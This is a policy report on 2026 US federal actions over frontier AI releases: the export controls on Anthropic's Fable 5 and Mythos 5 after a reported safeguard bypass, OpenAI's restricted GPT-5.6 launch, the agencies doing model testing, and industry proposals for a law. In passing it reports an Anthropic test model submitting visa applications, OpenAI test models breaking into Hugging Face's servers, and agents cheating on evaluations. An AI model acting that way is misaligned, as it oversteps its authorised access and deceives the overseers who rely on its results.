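Commerce imposed the restriction through an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies one company that it needs a license for certain exports. The requirement takes effect immediately, and the department does not have to write a public rule first. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* reports that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. Nobody had previously used one to cut off every foreign national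 in the world.

The directive restricted only foreigners, but Anthropic shut off Fable for everyone, including American citizens, because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). A user's location would not have been enough, since foreign and American colleagues can connect from the same office. Business customers made the problem harder because many build Claude into their own software, which passes on requests from employees and contractors Anthropic has no direct contact with. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised such companies to work out which of their foreign staff could reach the models, even indirectly.

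The directive also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Rozenshtein (2026) pointed out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that this might keep some of the researchers best able to fix the problem away from the model.

### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick relied on two legal provisions. The first, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The second, in the export regulations, lets Commerce require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown accepted in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the second ground some factual basis, but it found no precedent for using a provision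 about particular countries to restrict every foreign person. The risk from Chinese military intelligence also does not obviously explain why Canadians could not use Fable.

More fundamentally, it is unclear whether a person who uses a model over the internet receives any technology. The user sends a question and gets an answer, while the model's weights stay on Anthropic's servers. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau said that using cloud software remotely was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. Mayer Brown interprets the bill as a sign that legislators thought Commerce lacked this power.

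Commerce could respond, as Rozenshtein suggests, that a model's answers might be controlled technology if they contain what someone needs to build a hacking tool. Commerce could also point to distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on a huge number of another model's answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of doing this, so it would find it awkward to argue that access alone reveals nothing.

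The Harvard essay rejects both arguments. Lutnick restricted the models themselves, not particular answers, and the bureau has held that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release. The regulations also exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, from the deemed-export rule, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. If the possibility of reconstruction does not count as a release, distillation probably should not either.

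The essay seems to have the stronger argument about a total ban. Rozenshtein called the legal framework "facially plausible", but he wrote that on June 15, before Bloomberg published the letter. Even he thought a ban on all foreign access would need to be further justified by showing that Anthropic's safeguards did not work, which was the point the two sides disputed.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to have the directive struck down. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, so a court may never settle the question.

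Commentators quickly called this a licensing regime. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* concluded that a company now needed the government's permission to release a frontier model. The directive did require a license, but it differed from the approval a drug needs before sale.

| | Safety license, on the pattern of drug approval | The June 12 directive |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs one | Every company that sells that kind of product | Anthropic, for two named models |
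| When | Before sale | Three days after release |
| What officials judge | Whether the product is safe enough to sell | Whether foreign users could divert it to military intelligence |
| What the company must show | Evidence of a kind specified in advance | Not publicly specified |
| Who goes without the product until the company gets one | Everyone | By law, foreign nationals; in practice, everyone |

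The third row matters most for safety. The directive would not have applied to an American who wanted to use Fable to attack an American hospital. But officials could apply the same legal test to a model with excellent safeguards if they believed a foreign military might want it. Export law let the government restrict a model quickly, but it is poorly suited to deciding whether a model is safe.

### The dispute over the bypass

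A senior administration official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" for the export controls, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Officials said they had told the company that this release would be the first test case for the June order. They said that when they raised the bypass, Anthropic brushed them off and claimed that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was at a wellness retreat and could not be reached. They also said the bypass was serious and opened up the stronger model's full hacking abilities. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw Fable.

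A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that there was no retreat and that executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. The source said the first call included no technical details, only a request to take Fable down within 90 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything.

These accounts are partly compatible. Anthropic could have been willing to repair Fable but unwilling to withdraw it on 90 minutes' notice without an explanation. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Amodei resisted requests to pull the model voluntarily. An official who wanted the model offline before any discussion would naturally call that a refusal.

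The technical disagreement is harder to reconcile. Anthropic called the bypass narrow and said the demonstration it had seen revealed only a few minor software flaws that were already known. On June 30, after reviewing the evidence with Amazon and the government for two weeks, it said three less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. It also said that in one case Fable had written code showing how to exploit a flaw, which the June 12 statement had not mentioned. According to Anthropic, all eight other models it tested could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models.

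Outside experts mostly sided with Anthropic. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and specialists, including people at Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter on June 14 asking the administration to lift the restrictions, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. They argued that rival models had similar abilities. One signer, Joshua Saxe, told Reuters in a report carried by Virginia Business that Mythos was "almost definitely" the best model for finding security bugs, but only an incremental advance on existing models. Anthropic reported that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

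Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but it named the models it had compared, so other people could check at least part of it. The government published no evidence for its version. The comparison shows that other models could match what Fable produced in Amazon's report. It doesn't address what a determined attacker could later get from Fable with the same technique, which may have been what worried officials. Anthropic said the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos. That is probably right, based on the public record, though officials could have had classified evidence.

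In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Dilyn Loveless set out a reasonable case for acting before knowing the answer. If a bypass might give foreign users dangerous hacking abilities, the cautious course is to stop access first and settle the technical merits later. A few days offline does much less harm than a successful attack on a power grid. This argument would support a short pause while experts examined the report, but Fable stayed offline for more than two weeks. The argument also gives no reason to exempt the other models that could do the same things, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict them.

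Some observers suspected that this selectivity reflected a grudge against Anthropic. Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon had designated the company a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export controls. His reaction does not show why Lutnick acted, and Commerce did act on a report from a company with a large stake in Anthropic's success. But Commerce gave no public reasons for its decision, which makes the suspicion hard to dispel.

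### How the controls came off

The company and the government talked daily. Amodei took a hands-off role, which reduced friction, and Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick and other senior officials, according to Wingrove and Metz. On June 18, two Democratic and two Republican House members sent Lutnick twelve questions, reproduced in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026). They asked what evidence he had, whether other models had the same capability, and what would lead him to lift the restriction. They also asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the 2018 act requires before the department identifies a technology as emerging.

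Lutnick partly relented on June 26. In a second letter, he wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a license to provide Mythos 5 to its own foreign employees or to the organizations listed in an annex, including their foreign employees. Fable remained restricted. The annex listed more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

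Mythos 5 returned before Fable 5, even though it has fewer safeguards and can do more damage in the wrong hands, because the government could identify its users. Officials seem to have trusted a list of customers more than they trusted Anthropic's classifiers.

On June 30, 18 days after the first letter, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable returned to the public the next day. In his letter, which Reuters saw and Sobhan (2026) summarized in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, he wrote that Anthropic had agreed to:

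- detect and address security risks proactively;
- cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models;
- report malicious activity to the government.

Lutnick added that Commerce could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or if Anthropic failed to meet its commitments. The three commitments are broad, and he set no public test for whether the company had met them. The agreement also covers "future models", so it extends well beyond the two models in the directive.

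Anthropic's one concrete technical change was to train a new classifier that blocks the method in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. The company acknowledged that the classifier would also block harmless coding and debugging requests more often. Some of those requests are part of defenders' daily work, so the change made Fable somewhat less useful for the purpose the June order was meant to promote.

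The company also offered more than Lutnick's letter lists. It promised government testers earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, staff to work with the testers, and computing power for their research. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it began drafting a common scale for the severity of a bypass. The draft rates a bypass by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily people can find it. If Anthropic's account is accurate, Amazon's finding would score low on the first measure, since other models gave the same results. With an agreed scale, the two sides could have discussed the severity of the bypass on June 12 instead of arguing about who had returned whose calls.

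### OpenAI's limited release

US officials asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 after the company had been showing them the model for about a month. In *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, Stan (2026) reports that the request came out of conversations with the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House's science and technology office. Stan describes it as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. In a memo first reported by The Information, Sam Altman told employees that the government would be "approving access customer by customer".

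The preview began with about 20 companies on June 26, the day of Lutnick's second letter to Anthropic. OpenAI had thought it might need to stagger the release but had not expected officials to approve customers one by one, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

OpenAI described the arrangement more mildly in public than Altman had in his memo. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the company wrote that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government, and it did not mention approval. It still argued that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including cyber defenders. OpenAI said it had agreed because it thought this was the fastest route to a broad release while officials were still designing the federal testing framework. Altman was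 blunter on social media. His post, quoted by the Center for American Progress, began "Bad news" and explained that the company had been planning an open launch.

The case for limiting GPT-5.6 was weaker in some respects than the case against Fable, since nobody had publicly reported a way around GPT-5.6's safeguards. OpenAI rated Sol, the strongest of the three versions, below the "Critical" level for hacking. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack but did not build a complete working attack by itself. The limits also applied to the two cheaper versions. One of them, Terra, performs about as well overall as GPT-5.5, which was already on sale, although OpenAI reported strong gains in hacking ability for all three versions. Some of the caution came from OpenAI itself, which accepted that its tests could not capture every way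 of misusing a model and gave that uncertainty as a reason for a phased release.

CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. On July 7 a source told Axios that the administration had given the company a "green light". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes a White House official rejecting the phrase: "No such permission is required or granted." OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to everyone on July 9, thirteen days after the preview began.

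### Who chose the early users

Even after the restrictions ended, companies did not choose their early users entirely on their own. On the day Commerce withdrew its controls, Anthropic wrote that it was still coordinating with the government to restore access to Mythos 5 for the rest of its Glasswing partners, in the US and abroad, although it no longer needed a license to do so.

On July 17, CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the administration was now dictating which organizations could get frontier models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, took this to mean that the Glasswing and Daybreak lists already required government approval, and linked the change to GOLD EAGLE, the new clearinghouse for software flaws. Benzinga wrote more cautiously, in *Trump Administration Seeks Control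 Over Who Gets OpenAI and Anthropic's Most Powerful AI Models*, that future releases "could" need explicit approval.

The White House again denied it. An official said the administration does not approve private companies' releases and that decisions about timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies".

That denial is hard to reconcile with what officials had already done. Lutnick had attached a list of permitted users to his June 26 letter. On June 30 he wrote publicly that Commerce had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The July reports are less certain, because they rely on two anonymous people and because the June order itself provides for developers and officials to choose trusted partners together. A company in that arrangement might well feel that officials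 are dictating the choice, particularly if they can veto a name and it cannot, while the White House could call the same arrangement collaboration.

### How the industry reacted

Companies mostly wanted to know what the rules were. *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (PYMNTS, 2026), citing Politico, reported that Paul Lekas said there was a "real need for a formal process" and wanted to avoid one-off licensing of individual models. Lekas is head of global public policy at the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group whose members include leading AI companies. Some in the industry had even begun to miss Biden-style regulation.

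But companies hesitated to ask the White House for answers. Industry representatives told Politico they feared that pressing too hard could lead to export controls or some other blunt measure against them. A policy adviser who works with major developers said they seemed to be "walking on eggshells". This fear may be the most important effect of the June 12 directive, since it affected companies that had never received a letter.

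Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, called the system "almost vibes-based", a fair description given that neither company had a published standard to meet. He exaggerated when he said it had produced "an almost complete moratorium on new releases". The measures affected the newest models of two developers, and both companies had them back on general sale within two weeks of his remarks. Khan argued more convincingly that, because some officials had dismissed the risks, the government had not hired the experts it needed to judge them.

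Trump's allies disagreed with one another. Sacks had defended the action against Anthropic, but by the end of June he was warning that restricting access to the best American models could undercut Trump's strategy for staying ahead of China, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at Commerce under George W. Bush, welcomed the end of the controls but wrote on LinkedIn that the episode showed the risks of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking", CyberScoop reported.

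In August, after the restrictions had ended, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand was still asking the administration how it decides that a model is a national security risk, which agencies decide, what legal authority they use and what recourse a company has (Fortune, 2026). The House members had asked Lutnick for much the same information in June.

### Were these measures voluntary?

The June 12 directive was mandatory, because Anthropic could have faced prosecution for ignoring it. Shutting off access for American users was legally Anthropic's own decision, but the company had no practical way to obey the order and keep serving them.

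It is less clear whether OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 voluntarily. No law required it to, and there is no public evidence that officials threatened the company. OpenAI also had its own reasons to cooperate, including a wish to influence the testing framework. But it gave up its planned launch and accepted terms it had not expected and openly disliked, less than two weeks after the government had forced its main competitor's best models off the market. OpenAI could reasonably have expected a letter of its own if it refused. Its consent was real, but it probably would not have agreed to the same terms if Commerce had never acted against Anthropic.

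Anthropic's commitments of June 30 fall between these two cases. No statute requires the company to consult the government about its future models, so it could legally stop. But Commerce could respond by restoring a license requirement that carries criminal penalties. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation of nearly a trillion dollars, and investors would not welcome the risk that officials might switch off its best product again. Under those conditions, a promise can bind a company about as tightly as a regulation while giving it fewer protections. A regulation would specify what the company had to do and let it challenge a decision in court, whereas under Lutnick's terms he judges whether the company has done enough. When a reporter asked him on September 2 whether he trusted Amodei, he said yes, because "they've done what we asked", according to Axios'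 *Lutnick* (2026).

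## Which federal agencies are in charge, and do officials want binding rules?

No single federal agency is responsible for the safety of frontier models. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security can order a developer to restrict a model, but only under its power to control exports. The other agencies test models, give advice or help repair software, and depend on developers' cooperation. President Trump has said he accepts guardrails but opposes robust regulation, and his task force on AI has so far relied on warnings and voluntary commitments.

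### What each agency can require

The June order left the Commerce Department with a consulting role in federal testing, even though CAISI, the department's testing center, already had agreements with the main developers.

| Body | Role | Can it require anything of a developer? |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI (Commerce) | Tests models under agreements with developers and writes voluntary guidance | No |
| Bureau of Industry and Security (Commerce) | Licenses exports of goods, software and technology | Yes, backed by criminal penalties, though its power over remote use of a model is doubtful |
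| NSA (Defense) | Assesses models' hacking abilities and determines which are covered frontier models | Not under the June order |
| Treasury | Leads the clearinghouse for software flaws | No |
| CISA (Homeland Security) | Helps design the testing and directs the cyber defense of civilian agencies | No |
| Super Intelligence Force | Coordinates AI policy for the White House | No, though its leaders hold powers in their own agencies |

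The export bureau can act overnight, as it did with Anthropic on June 12, but it can't directly order a developer to test a model, publish a safety policy or hire an auditor. It can get developers to do these things indirectly by lifting a restriction in return. Commerce withdrew its controls on Anthropic after the company made several safety commitments.

CISA issues Binding Operational Directives. *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, an analysis by the law firm McDermott, lists them among the order's measures for defending civilian federal systems. The directives bind agencies, so one would affect a developer only as a supplier, for example by changing which AI tools an agency could use.

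The Treasury's clearinghouse coordinates the search for software flaws, confirms that they are real, and decides which ones need patches first. If a frontier model found a flaw in the software that controls a water utility's pumps, the clearinghouse could check the finding and help get a patch to other utilities that use it. AI companies and infrastructure operators take part voluntarily. The Treasury cannot use the June order to make a developer look for flaws or report the ones it finds.

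McDermott also warns that the voluntary arrangements could become a standard of care, the level of caution a court expects of a reasonable company. If a developer skipped federal testing and a customer later sued it over an attack carried out with its model, the developer might have to explain why it had not done what all its competitors did. Participation could therefore become legally important without any action by Congress or an agency.

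### CAISI's history, tests and budget

The Biden administration set up the AI Safety Institute after the 2023 executive order, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Axios reported that early in Trump's second term, people expected it to turn from AI safety to speeding up AI, but it kept testing models. In September 2026, Trump ordered the government to call AI "super intelligence" (Leong, 2026, *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence*), so the center's official name is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

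Its leadership has also been unstable. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, reportedly lost the director's job after four days in spring 2026, and Chris Fall replaced him.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made the center the industry's main federal contact for testing and research on frontier AI, according to *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, a page from the center's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Another NIST page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, gives the center the lead on unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The June order covers a narrower range of dangers, since its threshold concerns only hacking. The center is also meant to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign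 governments, according to the same page. Because the center both looks for dangers in American models and defends their makers abroad, it could be reluctant to publicize a bad result.

The tests are conducted under memorandums of understanding, which normally record what two parties intend but aren't legally enforceable. The department renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic around the time it signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements let CAISI test a model before and after release and do related research with the company.

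NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* adds that developers supply versions of their models with reduced safeguards. If a model refuses every question about nerve agents, evaluators can't tell how much information it could give a skilled attacker who found a way past the refusals. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, and evaluators from other agencies can contribute through the TRAINS Taskforce.

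By May 2026 the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026). Its best-known public reports cover Chinese models. In September 2025 it published an evaluation that found security weaknesses in DeepSeek's models, and in May 2026 it published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro.

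The reported June order to stop publishing does not seem to have ended this work. The center later posted an assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on June 16, a week after the Wall Street Journal reported the pause. Either the pause was short or it mainly affected reviews of American models, and the public record doesn't show which. The second possibility would be worse for outsiders trying to judge American developers' safety claims.

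CAISI also works on testing methods. It has published research on how AI agents cheat on evaluations, and on November 24 it asked for public comments on a draft guide to measuring uplift, which NIST announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift is the extra ability a person gains from using a model. A simple way to measure it is to give two groups of novices the same laboratory task and let only one group use the model. If 30 percent of the group using the model succeed and 20 percent of the other group do, the uplift is 10 percentage points. Developers could ignore the finished guide without penalty, but a common method would make companies' results easier to compare.

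The center has little money for all this. Its share of NIST's fiscal year 2026 budget was $10 million, according to *NIST Receives $55 Million for AI Safety Standards and Research* (Almeida, 2026). That figure may be incomplete, because Almeida lists the old AI Safety Institute separately, with a share of another $45 million. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year and has proposed a staff of 184. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, has recommended between $50 million and $100 million. Support for a bigger center doesn't come only from people who want more regulation.

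### A civilian evaluator or an intelligence agency

In June, officials were fighting inside the White House over who should review the most powerful models and how much the public should learn, according to Gizmodo. By then, one White House office had discussed giving the Pentagon a leading role.

IFP makes the fullest case for a civilian body. It wants CAISI to be "the government's central hub for AI expertise and evaluation", with the Commerce Department as the lead agency on frontier AI. CAISI would supply test results to agencies with expertise in particular dangers: the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention for biology, the NSA and CISA for hacking, and the Treasury for finance. IFP also wants CAISI to place staff inside AI companies, hire outside evaluators and report directly to a senior White House or cabinet official.

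IFP's main concern is that companies may soon automate much of their own AI research. It argues that if models improved very quickly as a result, officials could manage the change only through an institution trusted by industry, both political parties, other governments and the public. An agency that does most of its work in secret would struggle to earn that trust.

Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, made a narrower argument in his office's *CAISI Letter* (2026), sent to two White House officials on June 26. He said that published evaluations help other researchers and let American businesses avoid insecure Chinese models, and he asked the administration to let CAISI keep publishing "to the extent possible". He also praised the NSA's expertise and wanted the agency and CAISI to work together.

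The main argument for the NSA is that it can already do the work. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) calls it the only federal agency with the skills and staff to attack the best models as a serious adversary would. Tens of thousands of people work at its headquarters in Fort Meade, Maryland, some with classified tools that no civilian office has. Testers need to know how to break into a well-defended network themselves to judge whether a model can do it, and they may need to keep the results from foreign governments.

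CISA might have been a compromise, since it is a civilian agency that specializes in cybersecurity. But the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, describes it as "in tatters". The Trump administration has cut CISA's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials, and the White House has proposed cutting its budget by another $700 million. The Treasury has less experience testing software, so the NSA probably dominates the three-agency process, whatever the order says about sharing it.

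Most of the argument for the NSA would weaken if Congress funded CAISI properly, because a civilian agency can hire hackers. More money would not make it easier for the NSA to publish, and the agency has no obvious reason to become expert in biological weapons. It also has a conflict of interest, because it gathers intelligence partly by exploiting flaws in foreign systems and may sometimes prefer that a flaw found by a model stay unrepaired. So Budd's division of labor seems sensible, with the NSA testing for hacking and CAISI covering other dangers and publishing what it can. On a $10 million budget, though, CAISI could do only a small part of its share.

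The NSA may already have more influence than the order gives it. VandeHei reports that it examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them down, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". He compares this to a secret regulatory regime. He doesn't name the models, and they may include Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6, whose restrictions were already public. If officials have also rejected models that the public hasn't heard of, the White House was wrong to say in July that release decisions rest entirely with the companies.

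### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force, on October 4, 2026. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who directs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to the Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton...* (2026). Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members, according to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026).

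None of the four leaders comes from the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI and the export bureau. VandeHei thinks the NSA's hidden role in AI safety almost certainly helped Clayton get the job, since the director of national intelligence oversees the intelligence agencies. The choice suggests that the White House sees frontier AI primarily as a security matter.

The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on October 15. That started a 120-day period, ending February 12, 2027, for working out how the government should handle AI. According to Gold (2026), *White House's AI task force gets to work*, members commissioned a report from the president's council of science advisers. It will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". Members did not discuss new laws or rules, according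 to a White House account cited in Stan (2026), *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

Michael is to build a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. It could cover incidents that the state laws don't, such as thefts of model weights that have not yet hurt anyone. But no law would penalize a developer for failing to report, so how complete the system is will depend on what companies choose to disclose.

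Even so, the leaders warned AI companies that week that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". The task force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

It is unclear what would happen to a company that ignored the warning. The task force has no statutory authority, as Stan (2026) noted in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, but its leaders have powers in their other jobs. Ferguson's commission can act against companies that deceive customers, and Michael's department is a large potential customer that has already labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A developer might reasonably worry about either agency, but neither one's power creates a general duty to report incidents. Punishing late reporting through procurement would also raise the same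 complaints about improvised rules that followed the June directive.

Kupor's connection to AI safety is less obvious, but his office might help with the shortage of testers. The June order directed it to expand hiring of cybersecurity specialists through a program called the Tech Force.

### What the administration says it wants

Trump's early orders and plans treated regulation mainly as an obstacle. In July 2025, the White House published an AI Action Plan that promised to remove "red tape and onerous regulation". According to McDermott, Trump ordered the creation of a task force in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court, and tied some federal funding to states not having "onerous" ones.

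He did impose some requirements in the same period. A July 2025 order told federal agencies to buy only language models that follow "unbiased AI principles" of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The order binds agencies, but developers have to meet the condition if they want to sell to them. The administration set these purchasing terms before it showed much interest in the dangers of models it didn't buy.

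Officials seem to have come closest to endorsing binding safety rules in May 2026, when some publicly compared the coming tests to drug approval. But the order Trump signed in June disclaimed licensing, and David Sacks had reportedly opposed even that voluntary version.

Trump's own remarks in the fall changed from week to week:

- On September 14, Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", as the Associated Press reported that month in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*.
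- On September 29, he signed the Accord with AI executives. He has since called it "morally binding".
- In early November, he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters (November 2026), in *Trump says AI risks can be managed*.
- On November 19, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg (November 2026), in *Trump warns against robust regulations*.

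The November statements are compatible if "guardrails" are measures that companies accept and "regulation" is rules that a legislature imposes. On that reading, Trump changed his position between September and November on whether AI is dangerous, but hardly changed it on whether the law should require precautions. The phrase "morally binding" fits the same view, since courts don't enforce moral obligations.

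His task force probably shares that preference. The day before Trump announced it, the Wall Street Journal reported that the task force would work to prevent overregulation, according to AFP's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026). But if the science advisers conclude in their report that developers cannot reliably control their models, the White House will have a harder time arguing that developers' promises are enough.

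Officials disagree more openly about what they are already doing. Lutnick has written of approving Fable 5, while other officials insist that nobody needs the government's approval. A company deciding whether to delay a release therefore has to guess what would happen if it refused.

### The reported request to pause cryptography research

A dispute in early December showed how little outsiders may learn about a request with no evident legal force. Encryption protects online banking and private messages with mathematical problems that take too long to solve. VandeHei reports that over several months, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on this mathematics. They had not broken the encryption, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

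On December 3, the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and confine any further work to a small team that coordinated closely with the agency (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). Officials had made the request some weeks earlier. VandeHei writes that one of their fears was that China might steal the work and use it to make its own progress.

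No law or order is publicly known to have backed the request. The June order covers access to unreleased models and gives the NSA no control over what a company studies. Commerce might have had a stronger legal argument than it did over Fable, because an unpublished method for breaking encryption looks more like controlled technology than a chatbot's answers do. But nobody has reported that Commerce threatened to use export law, which would at most have limited who could see the results.

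It is also unclear whether the companies complied. In their joint statement of December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI did not announce a pause. They said their researchers had independently found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet, but that the findings posed no immediate threat and did not affect newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers. They also said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

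Restricting access would meet part of the NSA's reported request, but the companies had good reasons to do it anyway. The White House shared the companies' statement and one from Clayton, who wrote that "cooperation among these companies and the federal government is essential". VandeHei called the way the government and the companies had handled the matter "smart, proactive thinking".

On December 8, the NSA disputed reports that it had requested a pause and said it was not slowing AI, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026). That statement could be true even if the agency had asked two companies to hold off on one line of research, since cryptography is a small part of their work. A formal order would have left a document that a court or Congress could examine, whereas an informal request leaves the public to choose between anonymous sources and the agency's denial.

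## What do OpenAI and Anthropic want the law to require?

OpenAI and Anthropic have both asked Congress for a binding federal safety law, and they published detailed plans eight days apart in June 2026. Both plans would require developers to publish safety policies, report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers and submit to outside review. The plans differ most over what happens when a model does badly in testing. OpenAI would have a federal agency test the strongest models before release but let the developer decide whether to release them. Anthropic would let the government block a release, although in October it circulated a draft bill with such a narrow version of that power that many safety advocates turned against the company.

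### OpenAI's blueprint

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), dated June 2, starts from the laws of California, New York and Illinois. OpenAI calls its plan "reverse federalism", because the states work out a common approach first and Congress then makes it national. At a minimum, the company wants a federal law to require developers to:

- test their models for severe risks, apply safeguards, and explain why the remaining risk is under control;
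- publish a safety policy and transparency reports, with redactions for security and trade secrets;
- hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance, if they are large;
- report critical safety incidents that involve deployed models, including unauthorized access to sensitive weights;
- protect unreleased weights against hackers and insiders;
- refrain from retaliating against employees who report severe risks or violations.

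The severe risks include hacking, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and progress toward recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. OpenAI thinks recursive self-improvement may become the most important safety problem of the coming decade, and that officials know little about how far it has progressed.

Most of OpenAI's list is already in the Illinois act. The main additions concern model weights. State law requires a developer to describe how it secures them, so a company with weak security could comply by describing it accurately and doing what it described. OpenAI would also require the protection to be adequate, and a developer would have to report a break-in even if nobody had been hurt.

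The reporting duty may also be narrower than the states' because it covers only deployed models. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's servers in July were still in internal testing, so OpenAI would have had to report that episode under its own proposal only if Congress counted internal use as deployment.

OpenAI also asks for "enforceable consequences" when a company breaks these rules, but it doesn't say who would enforce them or how large any penalties would be. On lawsuits, it wants the law to preserve accountability for severe harms and avoid "blanket safe harbors", meaning rules that protect a company from all liability.

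In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique for the Institute for Security and Technology that borrows OpenAI's title, Khan (2026) finds many of OpenAI's terms too loose to enforce. OpenAI never defines "severe risk", though the evaluation, whistleblower and liability provisions all depend on it. In the annual audit, an auditor who checks whether a company followed its own policy may not notice that its public report left out too much. Khan suggests that developers file an unredacted copy with a regulator, who could then judge the redactions.

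### When state law would give way

With the federal framework in place, OpenAI wants Congress to preempt state laws that "seek to regulate the same frontier safety risks". A developer would then have to follow one set of safety rules instead of three or more. States would keep their power over other matters, such as youth protection, electricity and AI education.

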